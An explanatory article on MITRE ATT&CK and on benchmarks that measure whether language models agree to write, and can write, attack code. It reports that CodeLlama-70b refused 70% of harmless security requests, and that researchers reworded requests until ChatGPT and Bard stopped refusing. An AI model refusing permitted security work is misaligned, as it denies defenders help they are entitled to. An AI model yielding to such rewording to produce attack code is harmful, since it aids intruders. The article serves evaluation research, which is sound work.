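# Testing AI-generated attack code against MITRE ATT&amp;CK: what has been measured and what has not

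## What MITRE ATT&CK is and what can be tested against it

MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue and lets anyone use it for free. Security teams use it to describe intrusions in a shared vocabulary, plan exercises and look for gaps in their defences. More recently, researchers have asked large language models to write code for the attacks in the catalogue, or to carry out the attacks, and recorded how far the models got.

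### Origin and matrices

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its design, traces ATT&CK to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a live part of its corporate network. One team imitated real hacking groups while another tried to detect them in monitoring data, on the assumption that the intruder was already inside. Both teams needed a common list of attacker behaviour to measure how well the defenders were doing. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

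The catalogue has since grown into three tables, or matrices. Enterprise covers office networks and cloud services, Mobile covers Android and iOS, and ICS covers industrial control systems such as the equipment in a water plant. Each column of a matrix is a tactic, meaning an attacker's immediate goal, and the entries under it are techniques, the ways of reaching that goal. MITRE currently lists fifteen tactics for Enterprise:

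| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Servers, accounts and tools to attack with |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
| Stealth | To pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | To break the defenders' security tools |
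| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Knowledge of the surroundings |
| Lateral Movement | To reach other machines in the network |
| Collection | To gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | A channel to the compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | To get the data out |
| Impact | To manipulate, disrupt or destroy |

The table lists the tactics in roughly the order of an attack, but MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as unordered, and a single intrusion may skip some of them. The Cyber Kill Chain, which Lockheed Martin published in 2011, divides an attack into phases with a fixed order, starting with reconnaissance. It is less detailed than ATT&CK, and MITRE regards the two as complementary.

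### One harmless action at every level

The levels below tactics are techniques, sub-techniques and procedures. Suppose an intruder has taken over an office computer and checks whether it can reach the internet. The tactic is Discovery, because the intruder's goal is to learn about the surroundings. The technique is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), and the check is one of its two sub-techniques, Internet Connection Discovery (T1016.001).

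A procedure is the way a particular attacker carried out a technique. MITRE's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2021), the catalogue entry for this sub-technique, lists more than twenty examples. The criminal group FIN13 used ping and tracert, two utilities for testing connections, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used ping. The QakBot malware measured the download speed.

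Any technician does the same when a connection fails. According to the entry, preventive controls can't easily stop the behaviour, since it relies on ordinary features of the system. Strom and colleagues similarly point out that with Valid Accounts, the technique of logging in with somebody's real credentials, the login alone rarely shows that anything is wrong. This complicates the testing of language models, because a model that writes a three-line script to ping a public server has technically produced code for an ATT&CK sub-technique, even though the script is no cause for concern.

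The levels also form a looser hierarchy than a reader might expect from the IDs. One technique can serve several tactics, and one procedure can combine several techniques. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to inject code into a system process and read passwords from its memory. That single act involves three separate behaviours in the catalogue. Two researchers who each label the same generated program with one ID could therefore reasonably choose different IDs.

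### Versions, and the end of Defense Evasion

MITRE revises ATT&CK about twice a year, so a count of techniques means little without a version number. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the regular releases raise the first digit, while the second digit marks small corrections that typically add no new content. The Enterprise matrix has developed as follows:

| Version | Released | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
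|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | April 2024 | 14 | 202 | 435 |
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The figures for version 15, which also apply to its corrected edition 15.1, come from MITRE's *Updates* (2024), and those for version 18 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The matrix grew between those two releases, but the number of columns stayed the same.

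MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced that version 19 had split Defense Evasion, the tactic for everything an attacker does to escape notice, into two tactics. Stealth covers hiding among normal activity, and Defense Impairment covers attacks on the security tools themselves. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, by the security vendor D3 Security, notes that Stealth inherited the old ID, TA0005, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. MITRE also merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) with two of its sub-techniques to make a new technique, Disable or Modify Tool (T1685). A TA0005 score from 2024 and one from late 2026 therefore concern different sets of behaviour, which is one of the problems with comparing results across versions.

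The current version, 20, dates from 13 October 2026. Besides the Enterprise figures above, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 12 tactics and 78 techniques each for Mobile and ICS, with 47 sub-techniques for Mobile and 26 for ICS. ICS had no sub-techniques before version 19.

ATT&CK now also covers attackers' use of AI. The security company SCYTHE highlighted Generate Content and Query Public AI Services among the additions in version 19. Version 20 added more AI-related techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But a list of techniques is still a poor measure of how autonomously AI acts in an attack. Anthropic found that one espionage campaign stood out for how an AI agent orchestrated it, although the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did.

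### No difficulty scale, no weights, no pass mark

MITRE built ATT&CK to describe observed attacks. Strom and colleagues explain that the material comes largely from public reports on advanced persistent threats (well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for a long time), with some additions from offensive research. MITRE tied ATT&CK to real incidents to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. Relying on real incidents also leaves gaps, since most never become public.

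The structure of an entry reflects the catalogue's origin. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues list the fields: name, ID, tactic, platform, the permissions an attacker needs, examples of use, ways to detect the behaviour, ways to mitigate it, and some bookkeeping. No field gives a technique's difficulty, its weight relative to other techniques, or the criteria for having performed it successfully. Defenders can manage without this information, but anyone who turns the catalogue into a test has to supply it themselves.

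The percentage of ATT&CK techniques a model can carry out does not show how dangerous it is, because every technique counts equally. Discovering network settings counts as much as Pre-OS Boot, which involves planting code that starts before the operating system does. A model could score 60% on the easy techniques alone, and a model with a lower score could be far more dangerous if it succeeded at the steps where human attackers usually get stuck.

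If a model writes working code for one procedure on one version of Windows, that is evidence about that procedure and weaker evidence about the technique, which can be carried out in other ways. For example, an intruder can read a Windows machine's network settings with the old ipconfig command or with a newer PowerShell one, and a defender who watches only for the first will miss the second. Strom and colleagues use this example to argue that nobody can know every procedure in advance, that full coverage is unrealistic even for a single technique, and that people who map their work to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they mean. Their advice was for defenders, but it also applies to testing models. Some ATT&CK entries also require little or no code, such as logging in with a stolen password.

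### Will it, can it, and is its ordinary code safe?

Work on language models and "code security" mixes up three questions. The first is whether a model will write attack code when someone asks for it. The second is whether it can write attack code that works. The third is whether the code it writes for innocent purposes, such as a login page, contains holes an attacker could exploit.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts and found that researchers in the field routinely confuse tests of refusal with tests for accidental vulnerabilities. A refusal test gives the model an openly malicious request and scores whether it declines, while a vulnerability test gives it a routine programming task and audits the resulting code. Young and Moody name CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench among the vulnerability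 tests that sound like refusal tests. They also exclude capability benchmarks, which score correctness, from their review.

The discussion from here on leaves out accidental vulnerabilities. They matter a great deal to anyone who ships AI-written software, but a model's failure to include input checks doesn't show whether it is willing or able to mount an attack.

Willingness and ability are harder to separate, because tests of both start with the same request. A model with strict safeguards may refuse to write a program that it could write easily, so a capability test that counts refusals as failures will underrate such models. A weak model without safeguards may comply every time and return code that does nothing, so it is also a mistake to conclude that a model can produce most kinds of malware because it complied with most requests for malware. This second mistake is probably more common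 in casual reading.

### Seven outcomes a test can record

"The model did it" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in how much they should worry anyone. From weakest to strongest:

| Level | Outcome | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model agrees | The reply doesn't decline the request |
| 2 | It gives complete code | The program has no gaps or placeholders |
| 3 | The code parses | A parser or compiler accepts it |
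| 4 | The code runs | It executes in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, without crashing |
| 5 | It has the technique's effect | The state of the sandbox has changed, or the output is correct, as the technique requires |
| 6 | It works as one step of a longer attack | It starts from what earlier steps achieved and supplies what later steps need |
| 7 | It works against active defences | It still succeeds while security software or staff try to detect and stop it |

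Testing at levels 1 and 2 means reading the model's answers, which can be done by human reviewers or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers). Level 3 is easy to automate. From level 4 upwards, the tester needs a machine to run the code on, and from level 5, also a verifier, a program that checks whether the intended effect occurred. Each level takes more resources than the one before, which tempts researchers to stop early.

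The step from 4 to 5 is easy to underestimate. For the connectivity check, a model could write a script that always prints "online". The script is complete, parses, runs without an error, and even gives the right answer on a sandbox with an internet connection. Only a second run, on a machine without a connection, exposes the fault. A verifier can catch only the faults that show up in the situations it tests, and for most techniques, choosing those situations takes some thought.

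At Level 6, success also depends on the rest of the operation. A script that passes in a sandbox where the tester gave it administrator rights can fail in an attack where the intruder has an ordinary user account. A person or agent must also read the result and decide what to do next, such as changing the plan if the machine turns out to be offline.

A level 7 result always applies to an attack against a particular defence. A ping to an outside server would succeed against most defences because, as Strom and colleagues say of ipconfig, the command is so common that raising an alarm at every use would be excessive. But a defender with unusual rules might catch it at once. A report that an attack "evaded detection" therefore means little unless it names the product and its settings.

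The levels do not always form a strict sequence. A researcher can test one isolated program against antivirus software, which covers level 7 without level 6. For the Stealth tactic, the intended effect is to go unnoticed, so levels 5 and 7 partly overlap. An agent that types commands into a live machine may never write anything that counts as a program, in which case levels 2 to 4 hardly apply.

A success rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests. The model accepts 80 and gives complete code for 60, and 30 of those programs have the intended effect. The success rate at level 5 is 30% of all requests, 37.5% of accepted requests, or 50% of complete programs. The first figure reflects both the model's willingness and its ability. The other two come closer to measuring ability alone, but they cover only requests the model accepted, which may well have been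 the less harmful ones.

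## Tests of whether models agree to write attack code

In December 2023 Meta released CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models. One test consists of 1,000 requests for help with attacks from the ATT&CK catalogue. A model's score depends on how often it helps, and nobody runs the code it writes. Meta has kept the test in every later version of CyberSecEval, so it is a good example of where a statement like "the model complied with half of the requests" comes from.

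### How Meta wrote the requests

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, point out that code is neither malicious nor benign in itself. A script that encrypts a home directory could protect the owner's files or hold them to ransom. They decided to focus on intent instead, and to test whether models would help with openly malicious requests. They produced the requests in four steps:

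1. Offensive security engineers, who attack systems in order to test them, wrote sentence fragments by hand. A lead-up introduces the person asking, a context states the kind of help, and a third fragment describes an attacker's behaviour, such as scanning a network's ports for open services.
2. The team combined every lead-up with every context and every behaviour, which gave complete but rather uniform requests.
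3. Meta's Llama-70b-chat model rewrote these requests to make them more varied and complex. One result asks for a script that moves between machines in a simulated network with the help of a public hacking toolkit.
4. The final set has 100 requests in each of ten categories.

The fragments don't quite fit the aim of testing openly malicious requests. Some lead-ups describe the user as a researcher, security analyst or security tester, and some contexts ask for a benign example or a simulation. Meta counts a model as complying if it helps a self-described security tester simulate an attack, but many security professionals would want the model to help in that case.

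The shared fragments also make the set less varied than its size suggests. If the 100 requests in a category were independent, a compliance rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Since many are variations on the same behaviours, the real margin is larger.

Young and Moody list the ten categories as reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The list omits Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access and Impact, four of the fourteen tactics in the Enterprise matrix at the time, although Bhatt and colleagues describe their requests as covering all ATT&CK categories. The set therefore has no category for breaking in, stealing passwords, or encrypting a victim's files, even though the paper's example of malicious intent was ransomware.

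### How a judge model scores the answers

CyberSecEval counts a model as complying if its answer would help an attacker, meaning that it responds directly to the request and contributes significantly to carrying it out. Prose guidance can meet that standard, so a model can "comply" with a request for attack code without writing any code.

The software first checks whether the model refused, and counts every refusal as harmless. If the model did not refuse, a second model writes an analysis of how an attacker could use the answer, and a judge model labels that analysis malicious or benign. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of the suite for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, uses the same procedure. Because the second model is looking for malicious uses, it may wrongly find one in a harmless answer, which could lead the judge to make the same mistake.

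Bhatt and colleagues checked the judge's scoring of 465 answers by hand. They agreed with 94% of its malicious labels (precision), and it caught 84% of the answers they considered malicious (recall). Because it missed more malicious answers than it wrongly flagged, the published compliance rates are probably somewhat low. If both figures held for the whole set, a measured average of 53% would correspond to a true average of about 59%.

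That check is weak evidence about later judges. Meta's instructions for running the test, *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, use GPT-3.5-turbo as the example for both scoring roles. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini by default but used GPT-4.1 for its own published run. Changing the judge can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same.

### Compliance by model and category

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests. The Code Llama models, which specialise in programming, complied more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up four months later, suggested that models that are better at programming comply more often because they are more capable of doing so. Lighter safety training would produce the same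 pattern, and comparing a few model families isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Models complied least often with requests for evasion and execution and most often with requests for discovery and reconnaissance, with a gap of 34 percentage points between the two pairs. This may be because discovery and reconnaissance requests are more ambiguous. Administrators routinely scan ports and map networks, but few people have an innocent reason to hide a program from security software. However, Bhatt and colleagues also report in the follow-up that models complied less, on average, when a request could plausibly serve a harmless purpose, which is evidence against this explanation. It is therefore unclear from the published results whether the models reacted to how suspicious a request looked or to something else about the categories.

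### Later versions and the false refusal rate

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the attack requests, so version 2, from April 2024, added the false refusal rate, which is the percentage of harmless requests that a model declines because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. These harmless requests concern security and may look suspicious, but show no malicious intent.

CodeLlama-70b-Instruct complied with far fewer attack requests than earlier Code Llama models had, and came close to the leading models of the time. But on the new measure, it also refused 70% of the harmless requests, while several other models refused less than 15%. Much of its apparent caution was a tendency to refuse requests on the subject whether or not they were harmful.

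Average compliance with the attack requests fell from 52% in the first round (the follow-up's figure) to 28% in the second, and the gap between the categories shrank from 34 points to 10. Bhatt and colleagues took this to suggest that the industry had become more aware of the problem. The number of direct refusals supports this interpretation, since models rarely refuse technical requests without specific safety training. But the second round added Llama 3 and Gemini Pro and dropped Llama 2, so the two averages describe different groups of models, and the fall doesn't show how much any one developer improved.

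Version 2 also introduced 500 requests to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run the programs it writes. The requests are grouped into five categories created for the test rather than by ATT&CK tactic. Models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests. Again, a judge model reads the code and nobody runs it. Bhatt and colleagues chose this method because running live attack code is risky, costs more, and makes a test harder for others to repeat.

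*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) tested the Llama 3 models on the original attack requests. The models refused about as often as competing models did. They again refused requests in serious categories, such as privilege escalation, more often than requests for network reconnaissance. The paper also tested Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Screening both reduced harmful compliance by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and by 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. It also raised the false refusal rate from almost nothing to 10%, compared with 2% when the filter screened only outputs.

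A compliance rate can describe a model alone or a product with filters around it, and the two rates may differ by a factor of two. Comparisons between downloadable models and commercial services often mix the two. Bhatt and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might have additional safeguards that a tester can't see.

Meta kept both the attack requests and the false refusal test in version 4 and added tests of defensive skills. AutoPatchBench measures whether AI agents can repair security flaws, and *CyberSOCEval* covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports.

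The Inspect adaptation includes a small trial from April 2026 with five models from late 2025 and early 2026. To save money, the developers used only 23 of the 1,000 attack requests and 17 of the 750 harmless ones. For the attack requests, Inspect Evals reports these counts:

| Model | Malicious | Refused | Answered harmlessly | Share scored as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 74% |
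| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 0 | 22 | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 19 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 65% |

(Two of the rows add up to 22.) The developers rightly present the figures as a check that their software works, not as a ranking. With 8 malicious answers out of 23, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 55%.

The table shows why refusal rate and compliance rate need separate columns. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same safety score, but Claude refused ten requests and GPT-5.4 refused none. GPT-5.4 mini got the best score and also refused none. A model can answer a request for attack code with something useless to an attacker, either because it steers towards a harmless version or because it isn't capable enough. The score counts both as safe, but only the first relates to the model's willingness.

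### Young and Moody's review of thirteen prompt sets

CyberSecEval is one of many such tests. For a May 2026 review, Young and Moody searched five scholarly databases and followed up the references of the papers they found. They kept thirteen prompt sets that target coding models or agents, are public or well described, and score whether a model declines to write malicious code. They learned of one of these, ASTRA, only because its lead author emailed them after the search. Both reviewers independently recorded the main features of each set, then settled their differences. They used the published results without re-measuring them, so the review is a guide to methods and can't establish which models are safest.

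The test sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The smallest, JailbreakBench, is a general safety test in which only about ten prompts concern malware or hacking. The largest, CySecBench, is so big because OpenAI models generated it, first producing 657 malicious terms and then writing and filtering prompts around them. Adding prompts reduces sampling error without making the prompts more realistic or diverse.

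The categories are just as hard to reconcile, because the test sets classify different things. CyberSecEval's categories come from ATT&CK, CySecBench has ten types of attack, and MOCHA, a test of requests spread over several messages, has thirteen malware families. AdvBench, a general collection from 2023, has no formal categories. Ransomware, for example, is a kind of program, and one sample may use half a dozen ATT&CK tactics, while persistence is a goal common to ransomware, spyware and botnets. Young and Moody merged all the sets into 22 categories, which they propose as a standard, but they had to assume an even spread of prompts where a set gave no breakdown.

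Prompts also differ in whether they ask for a working program or an explanation of how one works. In an unpublished experiment, Young and Moody found that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but far fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. A prompt set with many requests for explanations will therefore make the same model look safer. This may partly explain why leading models of 2023 refused almost all of AdvBench's 520 plain requests, of which only 129 ask for code.

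RMCBench, a 2024 set of 473 prompts, shows how the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts. The eleven models tested refused 28.71% of requests overall. They refused 40.36% of requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to work on. These figures imply that about 60% of the prompts were descriptions. The same models would have had an overall refusal rate of 26% with an even split, and 40% with descriptions alone.

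### How far can the judges be trusted?

None of the thirteen sets comes with a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, adjusted for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The adjustment matters when one label dominates. If two raters each label 90% of answers as refusals, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

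Young and Moody want future test sets to use several judge models from different companies and to report kappa with a confidence interval. Their companion paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), does this for 1,554 prompts from four existing collections and reports a kappa of 0.876 among five models. The result doesn't carry over to refusal labels, because the models were sorting prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge, which is probably easier than deciding whether a long, evasive answer amounts to help with an attack.

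Models that agree closely may also be wrong, since they may share the same blind spots. Checking whether they are right requires comparing them with people. Young and Moody are too harsh in writing that none of the thirteen sets has such a human baseline. Meta's check of 465 answers is one, although it doesn't measure how well the human checkers agreed with each other. Young and Moody's own description of MalwareBench includes another.

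MalwareBench (2025) starts from 320 handwritten requests for malicious programs. The 29 models tested refused an average of 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of those disguised with known jailbreak techniques. A judge model decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates its quality on a four-level scale, from irrelevant to fully realised malicious code. Three experts also labelled 300 answers. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs about 80% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B's 69% and GPT-4o-mini's 67%. When the researchers merged the four levels into two, GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90%, so many of its disagreements were over fine distinctions in quality.

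GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of those three judges, is the default judge in the Inspect adaptation of CyberSecEval. It may do better there because the tasks differ, but users who keep the default should check its judgments.

The software that reads the judge's verdict can also fail. In the Inspect adaptation, three other tests silently recorded a zero whenever the judge wrapped its verdict in formatting that the program didn't expect. The developers fixed this in April 2026. Wan and colleagues found that an LLM judge itself produced false positives when it assessed autonomous attacks, and proposed using a consensus of several judges to address this.

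### What judge errors do to a result

Readers can't tell from an 80% agreement rate whether the published compliance rate is too high or too low. That depends on the judge's sensitivity (or recall), which is the share of truly compliant answers it labels compliant, and its specificity, which is the share of non-compliant answers it labels non-compliant.

Take a model that truly complies with 30% of 1,000 requests, and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

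| | Judge says "complied" | Judge says "did not comply" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complied | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Model did not comply | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The measured compliance rate is 41%, and the judge that produced this figure classified 83% of the answers correctly. It mistook non-compliant answers for compliant ones more often than the reverse, because there were more non-compliant answers to misclassify.

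A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion. The measured rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share of answers times the false alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30, or 30%.

The same judge would score a model that never complies at 20% and one that always complies at 90%. It would also shrink the differences between models, so true rates of 20% and 30% would be measured as 34% and 41%. The real difference between two models may therefore be larger than the measured one, and a low measured rate may consist mostly of false alarms.

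The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge's specificity were actually 75%, the same 41% would correspond to a true rate of about 25%. Estimating these rates requires labelling a few hundred answers by hand, preferably for each model under test, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's blunt refusals than on another's long, friendly evasions. It may also favour answers from its own model family. A single correction for all models would then leave the comparison between them skewed.

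### Why measure willingness at all?

Even with a perfect judge, these tests wouldn't measure whether the code works. MalwareBench, for instance, gives its top rating to answers that read like complete malicious programs, which is only level 2 of the seven outcomes. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked for complex, novel malware might not produce effective results, and they didn't test whether the pieces of code would combine into an attack. A few of the thirteen sets in the review, including RedCode and JAWS-Bench, also run code. For the rest, "the model complied with 53% of requests" means that it was willing to try, or at least to give advice.

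Whether a model agrees to write attack code still matters to companies that offer models as a service, because refusal is one of the safeguards they control. Bhatt and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee a model will never produce malicious code, but they consider refusal training worthwhile as one of several layers of defence. Wan and colleagues add that refusals slow attackers down, and that a series of them can alert a security team to an attack in progress. Both made the argument about code interpreters, but it applies to hosted chatbots in general, since an attacker who has to rephrase every request loses time and leaves a record in the provider's logs.

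The argument is much weaker for models with downloadable weights. Users can run these models on their own machines, where no provider sees the refusals, and a determined attacker can train them to stop refusing. Their ability to write attack code therefore matters more than whether they initially refuse.

Willingness tests are also easy enough to repeat with every new model or filter. A developer who runs the same requests with the same judge before and after an update can see whether the safeguards have weakened, even if the measured rate of agreement is off by ten points. The comparison should also include the false refusal rate, because an update that makes the model refuse more of everything also affects security staff who ask for help with a port scan or a malware sample.

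## Studies that inspect or run the generated code

Within months of ChatGPT's release, security researchers were asking chatbots for attack code one ATT&CK technique at a time and running the results. Later studies introduced automatic scoring, which made larger tests possible. But the scores measure different things, from how closely the code resembles a known solution to what it does on a test machine.

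### Early tests of individual techniques

In *From Text to MITRE Techniques* (2023), Charan, Chunduri and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard for code for ten ATT&CK techniques. They took the ten from a report by the security company Picus, which found them to be the most common in 507,912 malicious files from 2022. Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) came first, appearing in 31% of the files. The list also includes OS Credential Dumping, Scheduled Task/Job, and Data Encrypted for Impact, the technique behind ransomware.

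The chatbots initially refused, so the researchers reworded their requests until they got code. They ran each script in a sandbox, pasted any error message back into the chat, and asked for a corrected version. ChatGPT needed less rewording than Bard and could fix most of its errors. Bard often returned the same faulty code, and sometimes mixed two programming languages in one script.

Charan and colleagues give only one success criterion, that the scripts run, and they report no repeated trials, success counts or limit on attempts. The study therefore doesn't provide a success rate for either chatbot. With unlimited retries, a model that needs two attempts and one that needs twenty both end up with a script that runs, and the result depends partly on the tester's patience and skill.

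Two of the published scripts can reach level 4 of the seven outcomes (the code runs) without reaching level 5 (it has the technique's effect). Bard's script for OS Credential Dumping tries several tools in turn and reports success after each one. The Python function it uses to run them raises an error for a failed command only if the programmer turns that option on. Bard's script doesn't, so it would report success even if none of the tools were installed. ChatGPT's script for Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion is supposed to detect virtual machines. On Windows, it reports one whenever the computer's time zone has a nonzero offset from Greenwich time, so it would wrongly flag an ordinary office computer in India.

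*Unleashing offensive artificial intelligence* (2024) extends this kind of work to the whole course of an attack, from initial access to the final damage, and analyses which tactics and techniques language models are most likely to produce code for. It concludes that criminals could easily use the technology. It also proposes a defensive use in breach and attack simulation, where a company runs controlled attacks on its own systems to find gaps. A model could write several versions of the same technique, so defenders would be tested against more than one.

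These studies made it plausible that chatbots could help with many techniques, but they are now mostly of historical interest because a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Bard provides almost no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Similarity to a reference solution

A tester who already has a correct solution can measure how closely the model's code resembles it, which takes much less work than running the code. Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) did this for PowerShell in *The Power of Words*. They collected 1,127 offensive commands, largely from public toolkits that security teams use to imitate attackers, and paired each with an English description. They then trained three small models, CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen, on 80% of the pairs and tested them on about 113 held-out commands.

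The commands average about 15 tokens (words or symbols), and many just call an existing attack tool. The task is therefore closer to translating a sentence into a command than to writing malware. The tactics are also unevenly represented, with 430 entries for Defense Evasion and only four for Initial Access. A random tenth of the data may contain no Initial Access commands, so the average score mainly reflects performance on a few tactics.

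Liguori and colleagues used four similarity measures, including BLEU-4 and edit distance. BLEU-4 counts the sequences of up to four words that the two versions share. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one version into the other. They converted it to a scale where 100% means identical. After the longest training, the three models scored around 20% on BLEU-4 and 50% on edit distance. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no special training for the task, scored 7% and 34%.

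Measuring similarity character by character can give a broken command almost twice the score of a working one. Suppose, as a harmless example, that the reference is "ping example.com". If a model writes "pin example.com", one of the 16 characters is missing, so the similarity is 94%, but the command doesn't exist. If it writes "Test-Connection example.com", it has used PowerShell's own command for the same job. Turning the reference into this version takes 14 character changes, so relative to the longer version's 27 characters, the similarity is only 48%.

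The same thing happens in the study's examples. In one, the model writes out the full name of an option that the reference abbreviates, which lowers the similarity but doesn't change what the command does. In another, it inserts a word into the middle of a command's name, which leaves most of the text intact but makes the command useless.

In a third example, the description names one program but the reference starts a different one, and the model's output matches the reference exactly. The description doesn't indicate which program the reference starts, so either the published example contains a mistake or the model had seen a nearly identical command in training. The researchers split the commands at random between training and test sets, and toolkits often contain several variants of the same command, so some of the similarity between outputs and references may come from memorized training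 commands.

Syntax checks are more objective, but the models score similarly on them. A Microsoft checker found no parsing errors in 91% to 98% of the trained models' commands and 96% of ChatGPT's. Two of the trained models had fewer parsing errors than the reference commands, some of which contain unfilled placeholders. Parsing without errors is a level 3 result, which nearly every model achieves.

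In the Lisbon master's thesis *RedShell*, Bessa (2025) used the same data to train a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which beat all the earlier models on similarity. Bessa also tested whether the code worked, using a version trained on more data. A person requested code for each step of a ten-step attack on a virtual Windows machine with planted weaknesses, ran it and checked whether it had the expected result. The steps ranged from downloading a tool and scanning the network to forging a login ticket.

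| Model | Edit-distance similarity | Steps that worked | Steps that worked, ignoring wrong download addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedShell | 0.56 on average | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.34 on average | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder before the training | Half of the scores above 0.2 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ChatGPT's code looked much less like the reference but worked slightly more often. The specialised training more than doubled Qwen's typical similarity score but added only one working step. Much of what Qwen learned was probably the toolkits' style, such as which of several equivalent commands to use.

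With ten steps and a single reported result for each, a difference of one step could easily be chance. As the last column of the table shows, the results also depend on whether a wrong web address for a tool counts as a failure. RedShell and the untrained Qwen each failed twice for this reason, and ChatGPT failed once. Bessa expects a professional to fill in the address anyway. Without those failures, RedShell and ChatGPT are tied.

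### Expected commands in the answer

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) presents 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an intrusion, based on selected ATT&CK techniques. An answer counts as correct if it contains certain strings, such as the name of a suitable command. If the question asks for a Python or Bash script, the script has to pass a simulation in an isolated container.

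Each question exists in two forms. One states the malicious purpose openly, and the other describes the same technical task in neutral terms. The two researchers, who work at Cisco, ran every test five times. For comparison, they also sent the models 100 of Meta's CyberSecEval attack requests:

| Model | Complied with CyberSecEval sample | Complied when purpose was stated | Complied with neutral wording | Answered correctly (neutral wording) |
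|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The last two columns differ because a model can agree to help and still give a wrong answer. Gemini accepted nearly as many neutral requests as Claude, but only about 37% of its answers to those requests were correct, compared with 59% for Claude. Gemini complied most often on the CyberSecEval sample and the openly malicious questions, so a test of willingness alone would have ranked the least accurate model as the most dangerous.

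Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the risk from this kind of help moderate. They think a chatbot lets attackers learn known techniques faster but doesn't enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. They also expected accuracy to rise with more capable models, and the three they tested are now at least about two years old.

Fetterman's *Autonomous Adversaries*, published by the Cisco-owned security company Splunk, breaks down the results by technique and operating system. It compares the scores with data on how often attackers used each technique between 2020 and 2024. Ingress Tool Transfer, bringing tools into a compromised network, was the eighth most common technique, and the models scored 80% to 100% on it. Clearing event logs was the fifteenth most common, and scores ranged from 0% to 80%. The average over all models and systems was about 45%.

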